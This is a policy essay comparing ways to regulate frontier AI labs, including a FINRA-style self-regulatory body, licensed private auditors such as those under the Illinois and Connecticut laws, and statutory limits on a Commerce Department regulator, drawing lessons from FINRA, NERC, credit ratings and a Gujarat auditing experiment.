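Mark Thomas, who first proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI while at Harvard Law School, describes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in two articles, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) and *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Every brokerage firm has to join FINRA to trade securities. It has more than 3,000 members, and industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. Its board has 12 public governors, who can't have significant business ties to a member, and 10 industry governors.

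Suppose FINRA wants to restrict how brokers sell a risky investment to pensioners. Its staff draft a rule and its board approves it. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, then takes public comments and decides whether to accept the rule, often within a few months. FINRA can put a minor change into force on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

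FINRA's examiners then check whether firms follow the rules. If they find that a firm has misled pensioners, FINRA can fine it, make it repay customers, suspend it or ban it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid, began as a voluntary body in 1968. In 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that power companies had broken NERC's standards. In 2005 Congress passed a law to make the standards compulsory, and they became enforceable in 2007. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject. Unlike the SEC, it can't rewrite the text, and Thomas points out that it can't impose consequences if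 NERC's answer is inadequate.

### From Thomas's article to the Treasury's plan

Thomas argues that a lab that spends an extra month on safety tests loses customers to labs that don't. If the labs agreed among themselves to test for longer, they might break antitrust law. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulation, treats antitrust law as the main legal limit on such arrangements. A self-regulatory organization with compulsory membership and an antitrust exemption could hold every lab to the same standard. In April, Thomas suggested giving this role to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major lab except xAI.

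In June, Google made a similar proposal in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Its "frontier AI regulatory organization" could answer to the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each lab had followed its own published safety framework, and would report confidentially to the new body. Compulsory standards for the models themselves would come later. The body would initially be much weaker than FINRA, because a lab with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

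Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed on July 14 with a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that labs voluntarily submit models to the body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

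*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the essay won praise from people who seldom agree, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and David Sacks. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected that it needed a precise plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing. NERC's history supports his objection, because its own move from voluntary to compulsory standards took almost 40 years and came only after a blackout.

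Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the body would test models, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do.

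The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration later circulated a draft executive order for an AI SRO, but the effort stalled. By mid-September, the Treasury's version of the SRO would have answered to a Treasury official, according to Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. That week, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

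At the end of September, Trump instead announced a joint commitment with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also continued to oppose federal legislation. An AI SRO could not have FINRA's powers without such legislation, because the SEC's authority over SROs comes from securities law and AI models aren't securities.

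Thomas thinks the president could still start a voluntary version. The Defense Production Act allows officials to sponsor agreements between companies and protect the participants from antitrust suits, and agencies could refuse to buy models that don't meet the SRO's standards. But in February the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both the same act and the loss of its government business, so a lab might reasonably doubt that the arrangement would be fully voluntary.

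### Testing Thomas's design

Thomas's July article contains the most detailed design for an AI SRO. He had changed his mind on several points since April, including whether each lab should have its own board seat and who should fund the SRO.

Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (basic calculations) would have to join. Only a handful of models on the market exceed this. The count doesn't measure what a model can do, so Thomas wants to replace it with a test of capabilities. The supervisor would set the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it in their own favour. A politician could also change it to include or exempt one lab, so Congress should require advance notice of any change.

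Independent governors would outnumber those from the industry by two or three. On a board with seven independents and five industry governors, the five would need to persuade only two independents to win if they voted together. The labs won't always vote together, since complying with a rule may cost some labs more than others. In April, Thomas wanted to give every lab a seat, but he now wants the members to elect industry governors jointly, so that one company has less power to push rules that suit it.

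A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. This rule should exclude both friends of the labs and people the labs would refuse to work with. But three of the five industry governors could block every candidate. If three independents' terms ended while they did so, the industry would have five votes against four. Congress could prevent this by letting independents stay in office until their successors take over.

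The supervisor could veto a new governor but couldn't choose one. That would make it hard for a president to fill the board with allies. Governors would have staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board itself could remove them.

Thomas gives the supervisor more power over rules. Each rule would need its approval, as the Constitution probably requires, and it could ask the SRO to write a rule by a deadline. If the response was inadequate, the supervisor could write its own. Thomas expects that the labs would write only the minimum without this threat. He would limit the supervisor to subjects listed in the statute and require public comment, stated reasons and judicial review. A hostile president could still impose a bad rule, but it would apply to every lab, so it would be a poor way to target one of them.

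The enforcement powers are more worrying for neutrality. SRO staff would examine labs and impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests. The supervisor would handle large fines and the suspension of models already on sale, and could also act against a lab directly. Thomas includes this power partly so that the SRO can't ignore violations. But it would let a president's appointee suspend a model that the SRO had found safe. Congress could limit direct action to emergencies and cases where the SRO has missed a deadline, and require the supervisor to justify it to a judge within days.

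Thomas proposes funding the SRO through a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. If the SRO needed $400 million and providers had revenue of $400 billion, the charge would be 0.1 per cent. The labs would have less influence over the SRO than if they paid fees directly, though some of the largest providers, such as Google, also build frontier models. The supervisor would approve the budget, so a president could restrict the SRO's funding. Thomas would limit this risk by setting a minimum charge in the statute.

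### One model, from failed test to final appeal

Suppose Lab A's new model scores above the limit on a test of whether it can help someone make a dangerous virus. Lab A argues that the test treats ordinary textbook knowledge as dangerous. Under Thomas's design, the dispute could go through these steps.

| Step | What happens | How a politician could intervene | How a rival lab could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
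| Writing the test | Technical staff draft it, the board adopts it and the supervisor approves it | The supervisor rejects the rule or replaces it | Its employees, on loan to the technical committee, favour tests that its own models pass |
| The failed test | SRO examiners find that the model exceeds the limit | A White House official telephones the supervisor's staff | Its safety officer raises an alarm with the board |
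| Talks | Examiners and Lab A discuss a repair, such as a better filter | The supervisor threatens to act directly | It gains customers while the talks continue |
| Formal decision | The SRO hears the dispute and blocks the release | The supervisor presses for a quick result | It offers damaging evidence about the model |
| Appeal to the board | The governors uphold or reverse the decision | Past vetoes have affected who sits on the board | Industry governors vote on a competitor's product |
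| Appeal to the supervisor | A federal official reviews the case | The president threatens to dismiss the official | It lobbies the official or the White House |
| Federal court | A judge reviews the official's decision | The government's lawyers argue for secrecy | It files a brief |

Rivals have their clearest opportunity to influence a case when it is appealed to the board. Thomas doesn't discuss whether governors should withdraw from cases that affect their own companies. Every frontier lab competes with Lab A, so the simplest rule would be to have only the independent governors decide individual cases. A president's clearest opportunity comes at the next step, because he can dismiss the supervisor.

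The sequence is also slow. If the talks take two weeks and the next three steps take 30 days each, Lab A reaches a court after 104 days. By then it would have lost a three-month lead over its competitors. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress set deadlines for the supervisor, send appeals straight to a designated court, and decide in advance whether a lab may release a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals. Those safeguards would have to be very good if the model might help someone make a virus.

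### Capture by a handful of rivals

An industry that funds its regulator and sits on its board may capture it, bending its decisions towards the industry's interests. FINRA has faced this accusation for years. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, considered its fines too low and said some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but didn't use it in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigators, counted at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label.

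The worst case involved FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. Dealers on Nasdaq quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that for many large stocks the dealers almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC later found that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. According to Thomas, the scandal led the SEC to require seats for the public on the boards of such bodies.

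Thomas replies that any regulator can be captured, and that labs already influence policy through private lobbying. He also thinks a dozen labs would be easier to watch than 3,000 brokers. They would, but they could also coordinate more easily. The labs might compete to expose each other's weaknesses, as Thomas hopes, or learn to leave each other alone. Christie and Schultz discovered the dealers' behaviour only because the prices were public. Outsiders could not do the same with Google's confidential audit reports, so an AI SRO should publish at least its scores and the reasons for its decisions.

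### New companies and open models

Established labs might write rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Thomas doubts this, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little. He is probably right about the paperwork, but delays could still hurt newcomers. Google can live on its other income while a model waits for approval, whereas a start-up with one product may run out of money. Fixed deadlines for approval would therefore help new companies more than lower fees would.

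Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fit the SRO badly because their developers can't control who uses them. Thomas would make the companies that deploy these models in the United States responsible for meeting safety requirements, under rules set by the supervisor. The government would pay for testing the models, and a public registry would list those that had passed. Each deployer would have to declare that it had not weakened a model's safeguards.

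This protects open-weight developers from rules written by their competitors but leaves them without a vote. A slow registry would help labs that sell access to closed models, since customers couldn't legally switch to a free alternative in the meantime. Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on the board, which seems fairer. He would also exempt all models below the frontier.

### A supervisor the president can dismiss

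Gadinis thinks these proposals have the same flaw as a government commission, because each gives final authority to a federal official whom the president can fire. Thomas accepts that any supervisor will be under political control and relies on the private board for independence. He rejects the SEC as the supervisor because, despite its experience with SROs, it lacks the technical experts and security clearances to judge a cyber or biological threat. He would build the supervisor around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, and keep it in that department.

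The administration has since shown that it can easily influence that unit. It replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, Kahn reports, and the next director resigned after about three months. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which would let a president influence the centre without dismissing anyone.

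Gadinis prefers the model of international accounting standards. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee to write them, but the SEC refused to recognise its work until it became more independent. A board replaced the committee in 2001, and its members work full-time and have given up their ties to firms. A group of public regulators can veto appointments to the board but has no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

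A similar board could set standards for a safe model without deciding whether a particular lab had met them. Politicians would have less reason to interfere, because the standards would apply to everyone. But someone would still have to enforce them, and a president who wanted to hurt one lab could pressure the enforcer.

### What finance suggests about self-regulation

Steele (2026) makes a wider objection in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He accepts that an SRO could have a narrow role but argues that it can't replace public oversight. He also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

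The 2008 financial crisis supports the first point. From 2004 the SEC had supervised five large investment banks under a programme that they could leave at will. By September 2008 Lehman Brothers had failed, and two of the others had sold themselves to avoid failing too. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and said that voluntary regulation does not work. Because the SEC was a public agency, the case is evidence against voluntary supervision more than against SROs. Hassabis's first stage has the same weakness, though, because a lab could withdraw just as its model became dangerous.

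An SRO would also cover only some of the public's concerns. Thomas limits it to catastrophic risks and leaves out job losses and copyright. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem as well as proposing rules for it. A narrow remit makes the SRO's performance easier to judge, but Congress should set it, and other agencies should remain free to deal with the concerns it leaves out.

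The Cato Institute, which is much less keen on regulation than Steele, draws a different lesson. In the 1930s William Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" while the exchanges governed themselves. They didn't do this well enough, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules and penalties. Cato expects government control over an AI SRO to grow in the same way. Loose supervision would leave a private body with too much power, while close supervision would bring back the delays an SRO was meant to avoid.

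Cato proposes several small bodies, each tied to an agency with expertise in its subject. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. This would bring in more expertise, but a general-purpose model might need approval from all of them. If each of three bodies had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, there would be about a 14 per cent chance that at least one would block it. A president who wanted to stop a lab would also need to influence only one of the bodies.

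### Separating standards, equipment and tests

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, published a proposal that deals with capture more directly. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare labs that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before 2008. They don't think a majority of public governors is enough protection, because those governors can develop conflicts of interest too. They would divide the work into three parts and pay for each separately:

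- Standards: a body funded entirely from outside the industry defines what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- Testing infrastructure: the labs pay for shared tools, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.
- Evaluation: public-interest organisations test the models. RAND might contribute its experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

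Labs would sign a single multi-year agreement committing both money and access to their models, including unreleased ones. A lab that disliked a result therefore couldn't quietly withdraw its funding or its models.

The separation would make it harder for a lab to use its funding to get a definition of safety that is easier to meet. Some conflicts of interest would remain, because the standards body would still need money. Congress can cut a grant after an unwelcome decision, and some of the largest donors to AI safety research have also invested in labs. RAND does much of its work for the federal government, so a president has influence there too. An endowment, or several years' funding in advance, would help.

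Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a test of a frontier model, unlike a FINRA examination of a broker, might produce national security secrets that foreign spies would want. They suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Setting these levels in advance would make it harder for officials to classify a result merely because it contradicted them. The proposal doesn't settle who could block a model, so it would need to be combined with a supervisor or a court.

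### How much insulation an SRO adds

Routine testing would gain the most political insulation from an SRO. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models just by sending a letter. Under Thomas's design, expert staff would test a model against rules adopted in advance, and a board that the president didn't choose would hear the first appeal. If the supervisor overruled the board, the lab could show a judge the test results.

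The body would offer less protection in the cases a president cares about most, because the supervisor could still act directly and the president would keep his powers over military contracts and exports. A favour would be even harder to stop than a punishment. If the supervisor cancelled a penalty against a friendly lab, that lab wouldn't appeal, and its rivals might have no right to. The supervisor should therefore have to publish its reasons for lifting a penalty as well as for imposing one.

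The public loses some control under this model. Voters can't remove the governors, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to FINRA or other private SROs. The complaint comes from the right as well as the left. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the idea, but a year earlier the same conservative outlet published an argument for abolishing SROs as an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

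That drawback is acceptable for designing and running tests, which few voters or politicians could do themselves, but not for deciding how much danger the public should accept. Thomas's board might end up deciding that whenever it chose a passing score. Congress could keep more control by setting the acceptable level of risk in the statute and leaving the SRO to work out how to measure it.

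## Licensed private auditors

An SRO both writes and enforces an industry's rules. Congress or a state could instead license several competing organisations to check whether labs follow rules that someone else wrote. A licensed auditor would inspect a lab's safety procedures or test its models and report its findings, and a public official would decide how to respond.

The usual arguments for private auditors, as Wilf-Townsend explains, are that they can recruit more easily and act faster than government agencies. Agencies hire on civil service pay scales and can take years to write a rule, while an auditing firm can match the labs' pay for evaluators and change its tests as soon as a new danger appears.

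### Regulatory markets

The best-known plan of this kind gives private organisations a larger role than auditing. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Clark worked at OpenAI when the earlier paper appeared and later co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate AI labs.

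Suppose a government wants to prevent discrimination by hiring software. It defines the result it wants and licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods achieve that result. Every employer that uses such software must buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulator writes detailed requirements for its clients and monitors their compliance, while the government audits the regulators. Because all the regulators must achieve the same result to keep their licences, they should compete on price and convenience rather than leniency.

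In a later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark argue that existing AI laws have a "technical deficit", because they tell companies to manage risks without specifying what a safe system must do. Canada's toy rules are much more precise. A doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Governments hope that standard-setting organisations will supply similar detail for AI. But most members of the committees that write the standards are engineers employed by the companies that will use them. Hadfield and Clark call this a "democratic deficit", because private individuals would be making political trade-offs.

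Their plan works best when the government can measure results. A government can count how many women an employer hires, but catastrophes are too rare to show which private regulator is doing a good job. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 5 per cent chance. After five years, the safer group has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, and the more dangerous group still has a 77 per cent chance. A government would have to judge the regulators by the tests they run, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

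### Annual audits in Illinois

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). The law requires an annual independent audit, which has no equivalent in the other two states (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028.

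The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the text Pritzker signed, sets out rules for private auditors. Each large developer publishes a framework explaining how it will manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. It then chooses and pays an auditor to check whether it has followed that framework and met the act's other requirements for it. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs relevant experience but not a state licence.

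The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, although the lab may require it to work on the premises and take no notes. The auditor's report must describe any material failure to comply and assess whether the lab's internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials can also request the report, with redactions.

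A bad audit doesn't stop a lab from selling its model. If the lab has broken its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the audit rule covers, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of that, so a lab would probably worry more about bad publicity.

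The audit may not reveal much. Khan (2026) examined a similar federal proposal from OpenAI in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She objects that such an audit tests whether a lab followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified. She suggests that labs file a confidential, unredacted version of these reports with a regulator. Illinois could adopt this fairly easily, since the engrossed bill already exempts unredacted audit reports from the state's freedom of information law.

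### Voluntary verification in Connecticut

Connecticut's law is closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot with up to five "independent verification organizations" from October 2027 until March 2031. The act replaced a similar pilot that legislators had passed shortly before (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026).

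AI companies can choose whether to take part. According to Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, those that do gain a seal of approval and some help if they are sued. For example, if a patient claimed that a medical chatbot injured him by recommending the wrong dose, and the chatbot's verification covered that risk, the company could present the verification to the court in its defense. It couldn't do so if it had acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction that the verifier required. It also couldn't use the verification in a case brought by the attorney general or a state agency. A company that expects few private lawsuits therefore has little reason to join.

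| | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that volunteer |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | The Department of Consumer Protection |
| Who picks the auditor | The lab | The company, from up to five |
| Who pays | The lab | The act doesn't specify |
| What the auditor checks | The lab's framework and whether the lab follows it | Limits on risk that the auditor proposed and the state accepted |
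| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Participation must be "transparent", but the act requires no public report |
| After a bad finding | The attorney general may sue if the lab broke the law | The auditor can require corrections or suspend its approval |

Under Connecticut's pilot, each organisation that applies to be a verifier must propose its own definition of acceptable risk, a way to measure it and a target to meet. The department can reject the application, but the legislature did not set a level of safety for it to require. Hadfield, quoted by Fathom, is therefore generous when she praises the pilot for turning her idea into a working framework in which "government sets the safety outcomes". Two verifiers could approve models under different standards, and a company could choose between them. Connecticut could fix this by setting one target for each type of harm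 and letting applicants compete over how to test for it.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then the department may know how many companies joined, but probably not whether verification prevented serious harm.

### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

A company that picks and pays its auditor can reward a favourable report by hiring the auditor again. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required heavily polluting factories to hire private firms to measure their emissions each year and send the results to the pollution regulator.

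The researchers divided factories at random into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other, they made several changes:

- Assignment: they allocated an auditor to each factory at random.
- Pay: auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, so a factory couldn't withhold money after a bad report.
- Checking: independent technicians visited some of the factories soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
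- Bonuses: later in the experiment, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were often higher. They were much less likely to falsely report that a factory was complying under the new system. Auditing firms that worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms.

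Pollution also fell at the factories with the new audits, mostly at the dirtiest ones. Accurate reports put these at the greatest risk, because Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to close. An accurate audit in Illinois could lead only to a modest fine, so we expect a smaller effect on what labs do. The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

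Illinois only bars a lab from making an auditor's fee depend on the result, so the lab can still hire a different auditor the next year. The state could instead charge all large developers a fee, use the proceeds to pay auditors, and choose the auditors by lottery. It already plans to charge developers for the cost of administering the act, so this would add little administrative work.

The repeat measurements are harder to copy. A technician can compare the smoke from a chimney with a number in the regulations, but an Illinois auditor has to judge whether a lab "substantially complied" with its own framework. Two honest auditors may disagree about that. Repeat checks would work better for the parts of the audit that have a definite answer, such as whether a lab ran a promised test and reported the score correctly.

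### The warning from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies before 2008 had much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, with far worse consequences. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities, then paid an agency to rate how likely investors were to get their money back. The banks could ask several agencies for provisional ratings and hire the agency that gave the most favourable one. A few large banks supplied much of the business, so an agency that insisted on lower ratings risked losing an important customer.

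The agencies gave many of these securities their highest rating, then had to downgrade a large number to junk when house prices fell and borrowers defaulted. Their models had also underestimated how many loans would fail at the same time. The conflict of interest therefore doesn't explain every bad rating, but it gave the agencies little reason to look for mistakes that were making them money.

Government approval had made the problem worse. The SEC formally recognised certain agencies, and financial rules treated their top ratings as evidence of safety. Some investors had to buy highly rated securities, and banks could hold less capital against them, so people relied on ratings partly because of the rules. A licensed AI auditor could similarly mislead people if its audits were ineffective, because its approval would make a lab look safer than it is. Wilf-Townsend calls this "safetywashing".

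More competition between agencies might not have helped. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch took business from the two larger rating agencies, those agencies' ratings of corporate bonds became more generous and less informative. This is a serious problem for regulatory markets. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to revoke the licence of any regulator that lowers its standards, but the SEC failed to notice in time that the agencies' ratings were poor, even though mortgage defaults are much more common than AI catastrophes.

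After the crisis, the Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to new securities, much as researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. The final 2010 law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted such a system. Wilf-Townsend warns that understanding these problems is not enough to solve them, because industries can also influence how legislators design the rules.

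### Five labs and too few auditors

Frontier AI is short of the customers and qualified auditors that an auditing market needs. Khan writes that a pool of third parties able to audit frontier labs "does not meaningfully exist today". Even an auditor chosen by lottery could hesitate to offend a lab where its staff may later want to work.

The small number of labs also makes each one more valuable as a client. An accounting firm with 200 equal clients loses 0.5 per cent of its revenue if one leaves, while an AI auditor whose clients are two of the five leading labs loses half. The AI auditor therefore has a stronger reason to be lenient than most accountants do, so assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool matter more for AI than they did for Gujarat's factories.

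They may also be harder to arrange. Suppose there are three auditors and five labs, and each auditor has a 40 per cent chance of having to turn down a given lab, perhaps because some of the auditor's staff used to work there. If the conflicts are independent, all three auditors would have to turn down a given lab about 6 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five labs has no eligible auditor is about 28 per cent. The state could relax its conflict rules or train more evaluators. The second option is clearly better, but it would take years.

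Khan questions whether the United States needs a private market for auditors. She compares the idea with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, which uses private assessors because the government has too many services to check itself. There are only about five frontier labs, so she argues that government evaluators could do the work, might be ready sooner, and would depend less on the labs' money. She accepts that a mixture of government and private evaluators may make sense as the number of models grows.

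Her argument is strong if the main danger is that labs will influence their auditors, but much weaker if the main danger is that a president will, since he can dismiss the head of a government testing unit. Congress could use both, with government staff running the classified tests and private auditors repeating a sample of the unclassified ones. If their results disagreed, a judge or a congressional committee would at least know that something needed explaining.

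### Can a licence protect an auditor from politicians?

Wilf-Townsend argues that politicians would interfere less often with private auditors than with an agency's staff. A minister can give an agency orders every day, but might review an auditor's licence or grant only every few years. He also says nobody could dismiss an auditor's leaders "by letter on a Friday evening", which is how the Fable directive arrived. He adds that the law could require a formal process before the government ended an auditor's contract.

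Long licences would help somewhat. If three auditors hold seven-year licences that expire at even intervals, a president who serves four years will decide on 1.7 of them on average. Congress could forbid renewals, as it could for a regulator's term, but that would waste scarce evaluators. Letting an expert panel decide on renewals using repeated tests would be better. A long licence also makes it harder to remove a bad auditor, so the government needs some way to end a licence early.

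In Connecticut, the power to revoke an auditor's approval can easily defeat the purpose of using private auditors. The state's consumer protection commissioner may suspend or revoke an organisation's approval if the commissioner judges that its continued participation "would not be in the public interest". The other grounds, such as misleading verification or a lack of independence, are more specific, but an official who dislikes an auditor wouldn't need them. The earlier bill would have required a written agreement with each organisation, according to Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). That might have given an auditor some terms to rely on, although the bill also allowed revocation in the public interest.

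Federal law has a similar gap. Agencies normally have to warn a licence holder in writing and give it a chance to comply before starting to revoke its licence, but not when the "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". A law on AI auditors should list the grounds for revocation and leave out general ones such as the public interest. It should also keep the licence in force until a judge has reviewed the decision, unless the auditor has leaked secrets or committed fraud.

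Illinois does not license its auditors, so politicians cannot pressure them by threatening to revoke a licence. But the auditors depend on the labs they check, which leaves them less protected from the labs than from politicians.

Even a perfect licensing law wouldn't stop a president from punishing an auditor in other ways. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to revoke the security clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked, and Krebs resigned a week later. An auditor that needs clearances to test dangerous models would face the same pressure, particularly as courts seldom review clearance decisions.

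Licensing could also help a president favour a particular lab. He wouldn't need to control every auditor, because the lab could hire the most lenient one. If officials assigned one of three licensed auditors by lottery, the lab would get the most lenient one only a third of the time. Random assignment therefore protects against political favouritism as well as pressure from the labs.

### An independent voice on secret evidence

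Wilf-Townsend wants auditors to be an "expert counterweight" who can help the public judge officials' claims that secret evidence justifies withdrawing a model. During the Fable dispute, an auditor with access to the model could have tested the reported technique and published how much it helped an attacker, leaving out the instructions. The public would have had more reason to trust that result than Anthropic's own tests.

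The auditor would have needed access before the dispute began. An Illinois audit takes place once a year and covers the lab's framework, so it would be little help in a dispute that lasts a few weeks. A law could require labs to give auditors continuous access to their latest models and fund a small team to investigate urgent claims. The team would also need access to rival labs' models, since the public wanted to know whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, and competing auditors who each see only their own clients' models can't answer that.

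Some claims depend on intelligence, such as the claim that a foreign government is already using a technique against American hospitals. A private auditor can see such evidence if it has cleared staff and secure premises, as many defence contractors do, and if officials agree to share it. Khan notes that CAISI, although part of the government, still lacks the clearances and channels needed to receive some of this material from other agencies. A private auditor would have even more trouble getting it, and officials would have little reason to share evidence that could help the auditor contradict them.

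A cleared auditor who found the evidence weak couldn't publish that finding either. Congress could let the auditor report to the judge hearing the lab's appeal and to the congressional intelligence committees. It could also let the auditor publish a short unclassified conclusion after officials had checked it for secrets. That check would need a deadline of a few days and a judge to settle disputes.

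## Limits on an ordinary government agency

An auditor's report can't restrain an official who is free to ignore it. Congress could address that problem by leaving decisions about AI models with an ordinary agency, such as the Commerce Department, and writing a statute that specifies when the commerce secretary may stop a model, how, and for how long. The president could still dismiss the secretary, so the statute wouldn't conflict with *Slaughter*. Companies would rely on the conditions attached to each order rather than the independence of the official who signs it.

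Congress should give the power to the secretary rather than the president. Courts review most federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the act doesn't cover the president.

### What each limit prevents and what it costs

A closed list of risks stops an official from holding back a model because of its politics or a quarrel with its maker. If the statute lists only cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, an order to hold back a model for "woke" answers is plainly unlawful. The list doesn't delay action on the dangers it includes, but officials who find an unlisted danger have to wait for Congress, which could take years.

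Published test standards prevent officials from choosing the passing mark after seeing how each company's model scored. Standards are slow to write because agencies normally have to publish a draft and consider comments. Khan points out that a 2022 law requires companies to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count. Once standards exist, they can save time because a lab can test its own model against them before launch.

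Written reasons make it harder to decide first and look for a justification afterwards. The Pentagon completed its memorandum on Anthropic three days after Hegseth announced the result. An official who already has evidence needs perhaps an hour or two to write down what the danger is and how she knows.

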